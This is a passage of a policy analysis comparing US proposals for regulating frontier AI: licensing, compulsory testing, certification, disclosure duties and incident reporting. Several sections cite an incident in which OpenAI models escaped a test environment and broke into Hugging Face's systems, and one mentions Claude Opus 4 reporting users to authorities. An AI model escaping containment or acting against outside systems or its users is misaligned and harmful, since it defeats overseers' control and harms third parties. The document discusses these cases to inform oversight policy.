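Anderljung and colleagues therefore distinguish penalties, imposed after a violation, from licences, required beforehand. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. They considered requiring a licence to develop a model as well as to release one, since a model can be stolen or used inside the company before release. American law already regulates some research this way. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most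 people who work with certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test environment, so a check before public release would not have prevented the attack. Binding rules meant to prevent a similar incident would have to cover how companies test and use models internally.

Ball, who favors a light touch, replies that early rules are also hard to undo. Anderljung and his co-authors accept much of this. They warn that premature rules could become rigid and burden research that makes models safer. Like Mittelsteadt, they acknowledge that developers learn a great deal by releasing models, and they cite Amodei's remark that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Delaying a release could also lead to deaths if the model would have helped find a cure.

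These are real drawbacks, but Congress can repeal a statute, however slowly, or set an expiry date in advance. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a detailed plan published in August 2026, would end the whole regime after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The possibility of irreversible harm is a good reason to accept greater drawbacks, but only if the rules work.

### What the extra protection is worth

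How much a country should pay depends on the size of the risk and on how much more of it the rules would remove. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe in a given year if the government did nothing, and *L* the loss it would cause. The expected loss is then *p* × *L* a year. If the light-touch package removes a share *a* of the risk and binding rules remove a share *b*, the rules are worth having when

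(*b* − *a*) × *p* × *L* > the extra annual cost of binding rules.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose the annual probability of a catastrophe, *p*, is 0.1% and the loss it would cause, *L*, is $10 trillion. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year. If the light-touch package removes 30% of the risk and binding rules remove 50%, the difference is worth $2 billion a year. If *p* is only 0.01%, the difference is worth $0.2 billion. Rules that cost an extra $1 billion a year would be worth the money in the first case but not the second. They would break even at a probability of one in 2,000, but nobody can reliably tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand when the event has never happened.

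The gap between *a* and *b* matters as much as *p*, which is what people tend to argue about. If lighter measures removed 30% of the risk and binding rules removed 32% instead of 50%, the extra value of binding rules would fall by nine-tenths, as it would if *p* fell tenfold. If binding rules drove development abroad or made safety researchers spend their time on paperwork, *b* could be smaller than *a*, and a higher probability of catastrophe would then make the rules look worse.

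The size of the loss matters too. State laws count damage of $1 billion as catastrophic. With *p* at 0.1% and the same values of *a* and *b*, it is worth spending only $200,000 a year to prevent a disaster of that size. Expensive rules are justified only if the disaster is much more likely or much larger. People who expect human extinction can set *L* so high that almost any cost seems justified, and the formula is then little help in choosing between policies.

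The formula also leaves out several things. It treats a tiny chance of ruin as equivalent to a small, certain bill each year, although most people would pay extra to avoid ruin. It puts no separate value on keeping options open. The probability of ruin will probably change as models improve, so an agency that seems wasteful at first might be indispensable by its fifth year. On the other side, the cost of the rules has to include the value lost when useful products arrive late, which is harder to estimate than the cost of compliance staff. The formula also assigns a single cost to "binding rules", although the proposals differ a great deal.

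### Who could block a release

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, the same month Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the plans differ sharply because Anthropic's resembles aviation regulation in letting the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's could not block a release.

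The table compares Anthropic's plan with four others.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A government agency, or a court at the agency's request | The agency could act only on listed violations |
| Third Way, August 2026 | CAISI, or private auditors licensed by the government | Decisions would have time limits and be reversible where possible |
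| ARI, August 2026 | Senior federal officials named in the statute | An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court |
| ControlAI, undated | A licensing agency, or a security board with power to order a shutdown | Commissioners would come from both parties and serve staggered terms |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The NSA, through its recommendations | A 30-day review with one 30-day extension, after which the developer could release the model if the government had not finished |

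Anthropic's proposal is more tentative than the comparison with aviation suggests. It offers governments several ways to "block or deter" dangerous deployments and allows them to start with lighter measures. A covered developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see its unredacted risk report and publish a review. The agency could step in if reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or if an assessment found that a model, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under some of these options, a dangerous model could already have customers by the time the agency acted, whereas an aircraft has to pass its tests before it carries passengers.

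ARI would give the government a larger role. A regulator would set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and later revisions could not lower the level of protection. Federal examiners would monitor developers continuously, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, an arrangement close to the one Ball likes to cite. The rules would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. In an emergency, officials could immediately halt development or recall a model, but a court could uphold their order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

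ControlAI would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems. ARI also worries about automated AI research but would not ban it. Each developer would have to set capability thresholds for such research in its safety framework and specify what it will do when a model crosses one. Developers would also report on this research to the government every quarter, and within four business days of a major change. Because models that write software are useful to software companies, ControlAI's ban would restrict much of those companies' ordinary work.

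Anthropic and ARI would both leave developers who follow the rules open to lawsuits, which fits Shavell's general preference for using liability and regulation together. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), however, argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that compliance with a safety standard should sometimes reduce or replace liability, because courts make mistakes and the fear of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful activity. This might make rules more attractive to companies, but it would be risky while nobody knows how good the standards are.

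Critics of these plans expect gatekeepers to be slow or political, and Sexton concedes both dangers. Developers release models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. A president with power over releases could also punish a company he disliked. But Sexton thinks the government already has a veto, as the directive against Anthropic's Fable model showed, and that it uses this veto without clear rules. He wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. He puts its present budget at $15 million, while the Associated Press reported $10 million.

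Congress had considered compulsory testing before the American AI Security Act. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit powerful models to the Energy Department before release, with steep daily fines for those that refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Gottheimer and Lawler's newer bill limits bureaucratic delay by capping reviews at 60 days, but an understaffed NSA might let a dangerous model through by failing to finish its review in time.

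The bill would require a new review after a substantial modification, which partly answers the worry that a model can change after its first test. According to MeriTalk, the reviews would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's description does not include loss of control. A separate House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

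## Proposals between the two: rules held in reserve, disclosure duties and audits

Some proposals fall between a voluntary scheme and a government veto, putting some duties on developers without making them ask permission. A few would have the government prepare strict rules and impose them only if lighter measures fail. Others would require developers to report what they know or allow an audit, but let the company decide whether to release a model. Each proposal has to specify what triggers a duty, who checks that a developer has met it, and what happens if it hasn't.

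### Preparing to regulate

"Radical optionality" is Winter and Bullock's name for avoiding heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to regulate later. They think AI might change society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but a technology with that much military value will need some public oversight. Hiring experts and setting up secure channels takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. "Radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock would fund a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money, because a 5% chance of improving so large a transition would justify the cost many times over. Like a very high *L* in the formula above, this reasoning doesn't help an agency decide where to put its few experts.

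Winter and Bullock's plan includes some binding duties. Developers would send sensitive information about their models to a federal agency and publish the rest. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details but did not object to the idea. The government dropped the rule after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Once reporting worked, Winter and Bullock would add auditors to check whether a developer's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. They would also protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. They point out that releasing a model like Mythos to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

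Stricter measures could take the form of if-then rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs. Winter and Bullock would also let an agency update the definition of a frontier model, because a number fixed in a statute goes out of date. For example, S.B. 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

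CNAS makes a similar case but pays more attention to how an administration would carry it out. It wants the government to know what new models can do, change policy quickly, and respond to incidents. To speed up policy changes, a working group led by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council would write playbooks in advance, listing the legal powers available against each risk and the officials who would have to decide. To handle incidents, agencies and AI companies would rehearse together, developers would join an ISAC for AI, and someone would review each serious incident afterwards. CNAS wants this work done early because a federal rule typically takes two to three years. The length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between Trump's order for an AI Action Plan and its delivery.

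CNAS's fallback plan would prepare the government to compel information sharing and testing if voluntary arrangements failed. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act could supply the power to demand information. Officials used it for 17 industry assessments between 2018 and 2024, but critics said Biden had stretched a defence law into peacetime regulation when he applied it to AI, and the act's authorization had lapsed when CNAS wrote. The testing requirement could go unused for years, but it would be among the toughest rules proposed and is stricter than the report's general tone suggests. A developer could not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate, which comes close to licensing.

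### Rules for companies instead of models

Any binding duty must define who has to obey it. Most frontier-AI laws base that definition on the number of computing operations used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this number is becoming a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold in S.B. 1047. Models of its type also improve when they use more computing power to answer a question, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

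The amount of computing used in training is also hard to define. A law would have to specify whether it includes computing used to generate training data or to repeat part of a failed run. If a model keeps learning after release, all its later use might count as training. States could adopt different definitions, and developers would have a reason to favour whichever kept them just below the threshold.

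Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can reasonably concentrate on the product, because a medicine rarely becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory.

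Under this approach, rules could cover a developer's internal use of models, its handling of secret algorithms and its precautions against disloyal staff. A developer might have to report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model was legally new. Such a rule could also have applied to the internal tests from which OpenAI's models escaped.

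Ball and Ramakrishnan mostly leave open what covered companies should have to do. They think some transparency requirements are warranted and describe stricter options, up to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, without endorsing them.

A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law can already treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that this would be obvious. They admit that, beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, they have no very good answer to dangerous capabilities spreading to companies that spend far below the threshold. The California and New York laws, which combine a revenue test with a computing threshold, don't solve this problem either.

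### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Developers could also choose oversight because it benefits them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the following bargain.

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several competing private certifiers.
2. A developer that wants to take part picks a certifier. The certifier checks the company against its own published safety and security standards, and audits it once a year.
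3. While the developer is certified, people harmed by a user who misused its models cannot sue it under tort law, the body of law that lets victims claim damages.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the certifier withdraws the certificate.
5. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, and then all of that certifier's clients lose their protection.

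Several state bills would create similar bodies, called independent verification organizations. Winter and Bullock support the basic idea but note that a competent government office still has to license and supervise these private bodies.

Ball justifies the legal protection by comparing AI with the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, because telephones have so many uses that their provider would otherwise be liable for much of human wrongdoing. By Shavell's reasoning, a developer protected from such lawsuits will do only what its certifier requires, so the certifier's standards have to be good. Ball also suggests weaker forms of protection, including one that ends once damage exceeds a limit such as $500 million. That version suits catastrophic risk better, because developers could still be sued over the largest harms.

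The bargain does not cover loss of control. In April 2025 Ball wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people, the company could and probably should be liable. The Hugging Face break-in fifteen months later came close to his example.

Because the scheme is optional, it also appeals least to a developer that does not expect to lose a lawsuit. Such a developer may be unusually careful, or it may have released open-weight models whose misuse nobody can trace back to it.

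### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 would make evaluation compulsory but leave the decision about release with the developer. Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, enough money and access to classified computers. Once the centre was ready, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

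Private auditors would check every year whether a developer had complied with the safety requirements, including its own safety framework. Separate assessors, certified by CAISI, would examine models in internal use and measure how much AI was speeding up its own development. OpenAI would keep developers liable for severe harm, without the blanket protection that Ball offers. Federal agencies would refuse to use frontier models that lacked a recognized evaluation, which would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate.

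OpenAI's blueprint appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Both would require developers to report serious incidents, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision review of OpenAI's text. OpenAI's version refers to incidents involving "deployed models", so it might not cover a model's escape from an internal test.

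The institute mainly criticizes the blueprint for depending on measurements that do not yet exist. Researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own improvement, and even methods for measuring cyber and weapons capabilities are unsettled. OpenAI would have CAISI develop the missing methods with the companies it is supposed to measure. Because the benchmarks would largely determine what counts as dangerous, those companies could shape the law's effect by helping to write them. The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its duties depend on the term. Such definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later officials had still not decided what companies must report.

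OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. If Congress did that first, the institute warns, California's working law would disappear while its replacement still lacked methods and assessors. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this by delaying the override until a comprehensive federal framework is in place and phasing in CAISI's new duties. But a framework can become law long before anyone can run the tests.

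The deadline is another weakness, because the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI had the most work. The institute suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The American AI Security Act includes such an extension, but the Act also eventually lets the developer go ahead.

Missing measurements are an even bigger problem for a regime with a veto, such as Anthropic's. An official who blocks a release because of an immature test may stop a harmless product, whereas a mistaken finding under OpenAI's plan leads only to a public argument. A weak sanction therefore makes some sense while the tests are poor, but much less if a test clearly shows that a model could help cause mass deaths and the developer releases it anyway.

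| Design | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter and Bullock | Building frontier models, for reports; an unspecified danger, for stricter rules | A federal agency, then auditors | Not specified |
| CNAS's fallback plan | Evidence that voluntary measures are inadequate | Companies and outside testers, including government | No deployment until safeguards are adequate |
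| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Spending over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Depends on the duties that lawmakers choose | Not specified |
| Ball's certification | The developer's decision to join | A licensed private certifier, under a public commission | Loss of protection from lawsuits over misuse |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The planned release of a highly capable model; a yearly date for audits | CAISI and private auditors | Publicity and liability, with penalties for breaking the rules but no block on release |

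### When to use a reserve power

A government can prepare well and still act too late. One of Winter and Bullock's own examples of misjudged growth is the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. Officials with better information about AI could still make the same mistake. Winter and Bullock rightly reply that preparation shortens the delay once a government decides to act, but they do not name an event that should prompt that decision. CNAS would act on evidence that voluntary measures are "breaking down", but officials could easily disagree about whether that has happened.

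The easiest trigger to observe for a reserve rule is a developer's refusal to take part in voluntary testing. Congress could pass a law that makes testing compulsory as soon as a leading developer releases a frontier model without first giving CAISI access, and nobody would have to measure how dangerous the model was. But a developer can keep taking part while withholding awkward findings. CNAS mentions one whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to help the government assess weapons risks, for fear of liability and regulation. Anthropic was criticized for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report misbehaving users to the authorities, although other companies' models turned out to do the same. A developer that disclosed less to avoid such criticism could still give CAISI access, and so would not trigger the rule.

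A test result is a more direct sign of danger. The law could require stronger safeguards once evaluators found that a model could, for example, break into a well-defended network without help. Such a rule suits cyberattacks, where a test has a fairly clear outcome, but works poorly for loss of control. Researchers don't agree on what to measure there, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a dangerous tendency may emerge during training, when it is hardest to detect. Evaluators also need access to the model, so a rule based on test results would work only alongside one that deals with developers who refuse access.

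Incidents are harder to dispute than test results, but a rule triggered by an incident takes effect only after the harm. A rule that made testing compulsory once a frontier model had broken into an outside company's systems would have taken effect in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. It would still have been useful then, because the damage was limited. A rule triggered only by mass casualties would be nearly useless, so the trigger must include near misses, which requires a duty to report them.

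Acting too early is a danger as well. CNAS argues that the country would have lost important advances if it had complied with the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Winter and Bullock concede that an agency with new powers may look for reasons to use them, and rely on elected officials to restrain it. A specific trigger would help guard against acting too early or too late, because the rules would take effect when the event named in the law occurred, regardless of how alarmed or complacent people were.

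Somebody must also declare that the triggering event has happened. Congress can take more than a year to pass a major bill. A president can act in a day, but Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan because a government might abuse them. It would probably work best for Congress to define the trigger in advance and for an agency to make a written finding of fact that a court can review. CAISI has the expertise to judge a test, but it depends on developers' goodwill for access, so its staff would have a reason to put off declaring that a developer has stopped cooperating. The working group that CNAS proposes would be better suited to that decision.

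### Auditors whom developers choose

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Ball's scheme has this risk. He draws on a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who expect companies to compare private regulators by cost and efficiency, and a strict regulator will often cost more.

Ball's answer is a shared penalty. If a developer that uses a lax certifier causes a major harm and the commission revokes the certifier's licence, the certifier's other clients lose their protection too. This gives developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and with only about five frontier developers it may be too blunt to use. Revoking one licence could remove protection from much of the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so commissioners might be reluctant to do it.

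The penalty also comes too late if laxity shows up only in a disaster. Suppose careless certification raises the annual chance of a catastrophe to 1%. There would still be about a 90% chance that ten years passed without one, and the certifier would look as good as its strictest competitor. The reviews that Ball wants before each licence renewal are therefore more important than the threat of revocation. Commissioners would have to repeat some of the certifier's tests themselves, which requires the technical staff that private certification was meant to save the government from hiring.

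The Institute for Security and Technology notes that standard ways to keep auditors independent include making developers change auditors regularly and having someone else choose them. It also points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's plan tests whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but not whether the public report is complete or whether the company had good reason to redact parts of it. Even an honest auditor could pass a developer with a weak framework every year. The institute would have developers file an unredacted copy of the report with a regulator, and Winter and Bullock would have auditors judge whether the policies themselves are good.

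The government could do the assessments itself. American agencies rely on private assessors to check cloud-computing services because there are too many for officials to examine, but that reason hardly applies to a handful of frontier developers. Government assessors would not depend on the companies for fees, and they could work more easily with classified data about weapons. But they would come largely from the same companies and might hope to return, so the institute wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods before they move between government and industry. Private certifiers might still develop better methods, as Ball hopes, particularly for checking a company's internal controls. For tests of weapons and cyber capabilities, the case for government assessors is stronger, at least until there are enough qualified private ones.

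## Does voluntary sharing tell the government what it needs to know?

Auditors and government testers can examine only the models and records that they know about and are shown. In the United States, most of this information is shared voluntarily, through several channels that carry different kinds of information and offer different legal protection.

### What developers tell officials

The best-established channels for voluntary sharing are CAISI's testing agreements and the early-access scheme under Executive Order 14409. Both cover models that the developer chooses to submit, so a developer can take part in both without disclosing a stronger model that only its staff use, or an accident during its tests.

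The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers a narrower kind of message. A company that finds traces of an attack may send the government "cyber threat indicators", technical details such as the address an attacker used or the flaw they exploited, along with the defensive measures that worked. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains that the act protects companies from liability for doing so. The act also exempts the information from public-records requests and lets companies share it with one another without breaching antitrust law. A developer that caught foreign hackers in its network could therefore report them with some confidence. It would have much less confidence in reporting that its own model had learned to design a toxin, because that isn't an attack on a computer network.

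Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president survey companies to find out what the country's industry is capable of, and a company that receives a survey has to answer it. The quarterly survey that Frazier and Rozenshtein propose would also help officials judge how far ahead of its adversaries the United States is. Section 705 puts no general duty on developers, but it is an odd fit in a light-touch package because it works by requiring companies to answer.

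A survey also has weaknesses. A company could discover a dangerous capability the day after sending its answers and say nothing for three months, and officials have to know what to ask. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) warns that companies may withhold information from the British and American testing institutes unless the law requires them to share it. Thurnherr thinks this would do the most damage where an institute can't enforce a request or doesn't know what to request. Section 705 solves only the enforcement problem.

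The power to send surveys also keeps expiring. Most of the Defense Production Act's powers ended on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them for four months, then renewed them in the annual defence bill (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but only until 30 September 2026. In June, Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding five years. Without a further extension, officials can't rely on the survey power after September.

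### What officials and rivals tell developers

Developers also need warnings from intelligence agencies about attempts to steal their models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about what would most improve AI security. It ranks better sharing of threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign theft and sabotage. This high ranking suggests that current sharing doesn't work well enough. Several of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

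Someone must be able to receive classified warnings, so the paper recommends personnel vetting suited to people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and dedicated channels for incident reports. For example, a vetted security chief at a developer could learn that a foreign service had targeted a particular supplier.

Developers can lawfully compare testing methods through the Frontier Model Forum, but Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that they risk antitrust trouble even by exchanging product plans, release schedules or forecasts of their models' capabilities. That information would give a rival, or a government watching the whole industry, the most warning.

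A voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act would give developers a defence in civil and criminal antitrust cases. They could still be sued, and would then have to show that the agreement covered what they did. The attorney general would first have to consider whether the forum could already achieve the agreement's purpose without it. The agreement must also serve the national defence, but the act's definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to counter AI-aided hacking would probably qualify.

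The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. A planned AI cybersecurity clearinghouse would deal with software flaws. An ISAC is well suited to urgent technical warnings, such as a new way to trick an agent into revealing passwords, but less suited to a developer reporting an unreleased model that its own staff find frightening.

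### Why a company might speak up

Companies with good news have a reason to disclose it, and this can put pressure on companies with bad news to disclose too. Suppose officials know that every developer has tested its newest model for dangerous skills, and that they can check any result a developer shows them. Suppose also that danger is scored from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely. If all the developers kept quiet, officials would assume an average danger of 0.5, so any developer with a lower score would gain by revealing it. The remaining silent developers would then average 0.75, so those below 0.75 would reveal their scores as well. This continues until only the worst stay silent, and officials can then infer that their scores are bad. Economists call this process unravelling. It is the best theoretical argument for voluntary sharing, because officials learn the bad news without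 having to demand it.

Unravelling stops early if officials don't know whether a developer has anything to reveal. Let *q* be the probability that it does. A developer will now disclose its result only if the danger is below some cut-off *t*, the point at which it would look equally dangerous whether it spoke or not. Two kinds of developer stay silent. A share 1 − *q* has nothing to report, and officials assume an average danger of 0.5 for them. A share *q*(1 − *t*) is hiding a result between *t* and 1, with an average of (1 + *t*)/2. Setting the average of the whole silent group equal to *t* gives

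*qt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0, so *t* = (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*.

If officials are 90% sure that a developer has a result, *t* is about 0.76 and the worst 24% of results stay hidden. If they think there is only a 10% chance, *t* falls to about 0.51 and the worst 49% stay hidden. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that voluntary sharing will work better when officials expect a result. Officials expect developers to test major models before release, so they would notice if the results were missing. But they have no reason to expect a report about an agent that escaped from an internal test, so they can't distinguish a developer that hides such an incident from one that had none.

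Officials also have to recognise what a developer has left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many frameworks promised only that a company "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or used words like "severe" without defining them. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept promises this vague, let alone notice that it hasn't published a particular measurement. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is. A company that combined the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

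### Why it might not

Sharing information also carries risks, including leaks. The methods that evaluators use to draw out a model's dangerous skills could help a criminal do the same, and a detailed report of a break-in at a developer could show a thief where its defences are weak. Thurnherr would keep detailed versions of such reports out of the wider network of national AI institutes, but would share lower-risk material by default, including evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident. Companies might stop confiding in an institute that passed on secrets too freely.

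Liability is harder to deal with. A developer's report on how its agent broke into someone else's computers may become evidence against the developer. Soon after the Hugging Face breach, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the incident would probably raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock-market listing at the time, so its executives had to consider investors as well as legal risk.

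Voluntary sharing also has a free-rider problem. A developer that reports a near miss faces embarrassment and legal risk, while its rivals learn the lesson without facing either. All of them might be safer if everyone reported, yet each would prefer to learn from the others' reports without contributing its own. Confidentiality and legal protection reduce the fear of leaks and lawsuits, but neither gives a company much reason to contribute if it can get other companies' reports anyway. An exchange could require members to contribute, but it would need some way of knowing when a member was holding something back.

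### Ten years of sharing cyber threats

The government has long tried voluntary sharing with legal protection in cybersecurity. Under the 2015 act, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system through which computers at companies and government agencies exchange threat indicators within minutes. In a September 2024 audit, the Homeland Security inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Agency officials attributed the fall mainly to one large federal contributor that stopped sending indicators because of security concerns. The auditors also criticised the agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors.

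Legal protection was in force throughout those years, so it can't be enough on its own to sustain a sharing system. But the audit is weaker evidence that companies are unwilling to share, since the main loss came from a government agency. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, because a million outdated internet addresses may be worth less than one timely telephone call. The dependence on a single large contributor is the finding that applies best to AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI exchange would lose a large part of its information if one of them left.

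Congress has let the act lapse twice since it was due to expire on 30 September 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 extends it to 11 December (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision.

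Hardly anyone in this dispute objects to sharing threat indicators. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security committee, wants any long-term renewal of the information-sharing law to include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The defence bill that could carry the renewal stalled in the Senate in July, when a vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46. Democrats cited military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. Banks and utilities are among those pressing for renewal (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026), but they still can't plan beyond the second week of December. In practice, information sharing needs a law to protect the people who share, and that law has been difficult to pass, even though advocates often present sharing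 as something a country can do without difficult legislation.

### An earlier set of promises

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. One commitment was to share information with governments and each other about safety risks, dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

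The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no tests and applied each test to all 16 companies, for 480 judgments in all. A company passed a test only if its published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers excluded leaks and press reports. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

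Wang and colleagues divided the promise to share information into four tests. A company had to show that it shared information with other companies and with governments, that it belonged to a forum or had some other mechanism for doing so, and that information about risks passed through it. A company could pass all four and still withhold its most serious concerns, because the tests establish that a channel exists but not what is shared through it. It could also fail them while briefing officials every week. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and that they may not be free to reveal what they have told a government. A score of zero therefore means that outsiders have no proof of sharing. The same problem applies to security, where companies have good reasons not to describe their security measures.

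The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places. Membership may have helped, but these were also rich companies with large safety teams, and most of them had signed in the first round. The study's more useful finding is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises, and two years later outsiders still couldn't tell what companies had changed because of them. Wang and colleagues suggest making companies publish a report on each commitment six months after signing. The White House accord of September 2026 so far has no way to monitor its promises either.

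### A compulsory incident regime

The main alternative is to require developers to report when something goes wrong. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, March 2025) proposes a three-phase federal scheme.

1. *Preparation.* Before releasing a frontier system, a developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. It might claim, for example, that the system can't help someone without security expertise find and exploit a flaw in realistic conditions. Any event that weakens one of these claims counts as an incident.
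2. *Rapid response.* The developer tells a government agency about an incident immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. The agency can coordinate emergency measures to contain the harm.
3. *Hardening defences.* The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the system and to relevant documents. It can then require every relevant developer, including those that had no incident, to improve its safety and security procedures.

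Ortega works at Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. He modelled each phase on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Airlines and nuclear plants have to report some near misses as well as accidents, and his definition of an AI incident covers both. If a user almost succeeds in getting help with a weapon, the attempt weakens the developer's claim that its safeguards work, even if nobody died.

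The definition also lets developers influence how much they will have to report, because a vague claim may be almost impossible to disprove. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined suggest that many companies would make vague claims. To prevent this, an agency would have to reject badly written cases before release, which would bring it closer to the licensing that supporters of lighter measures want to avoid.

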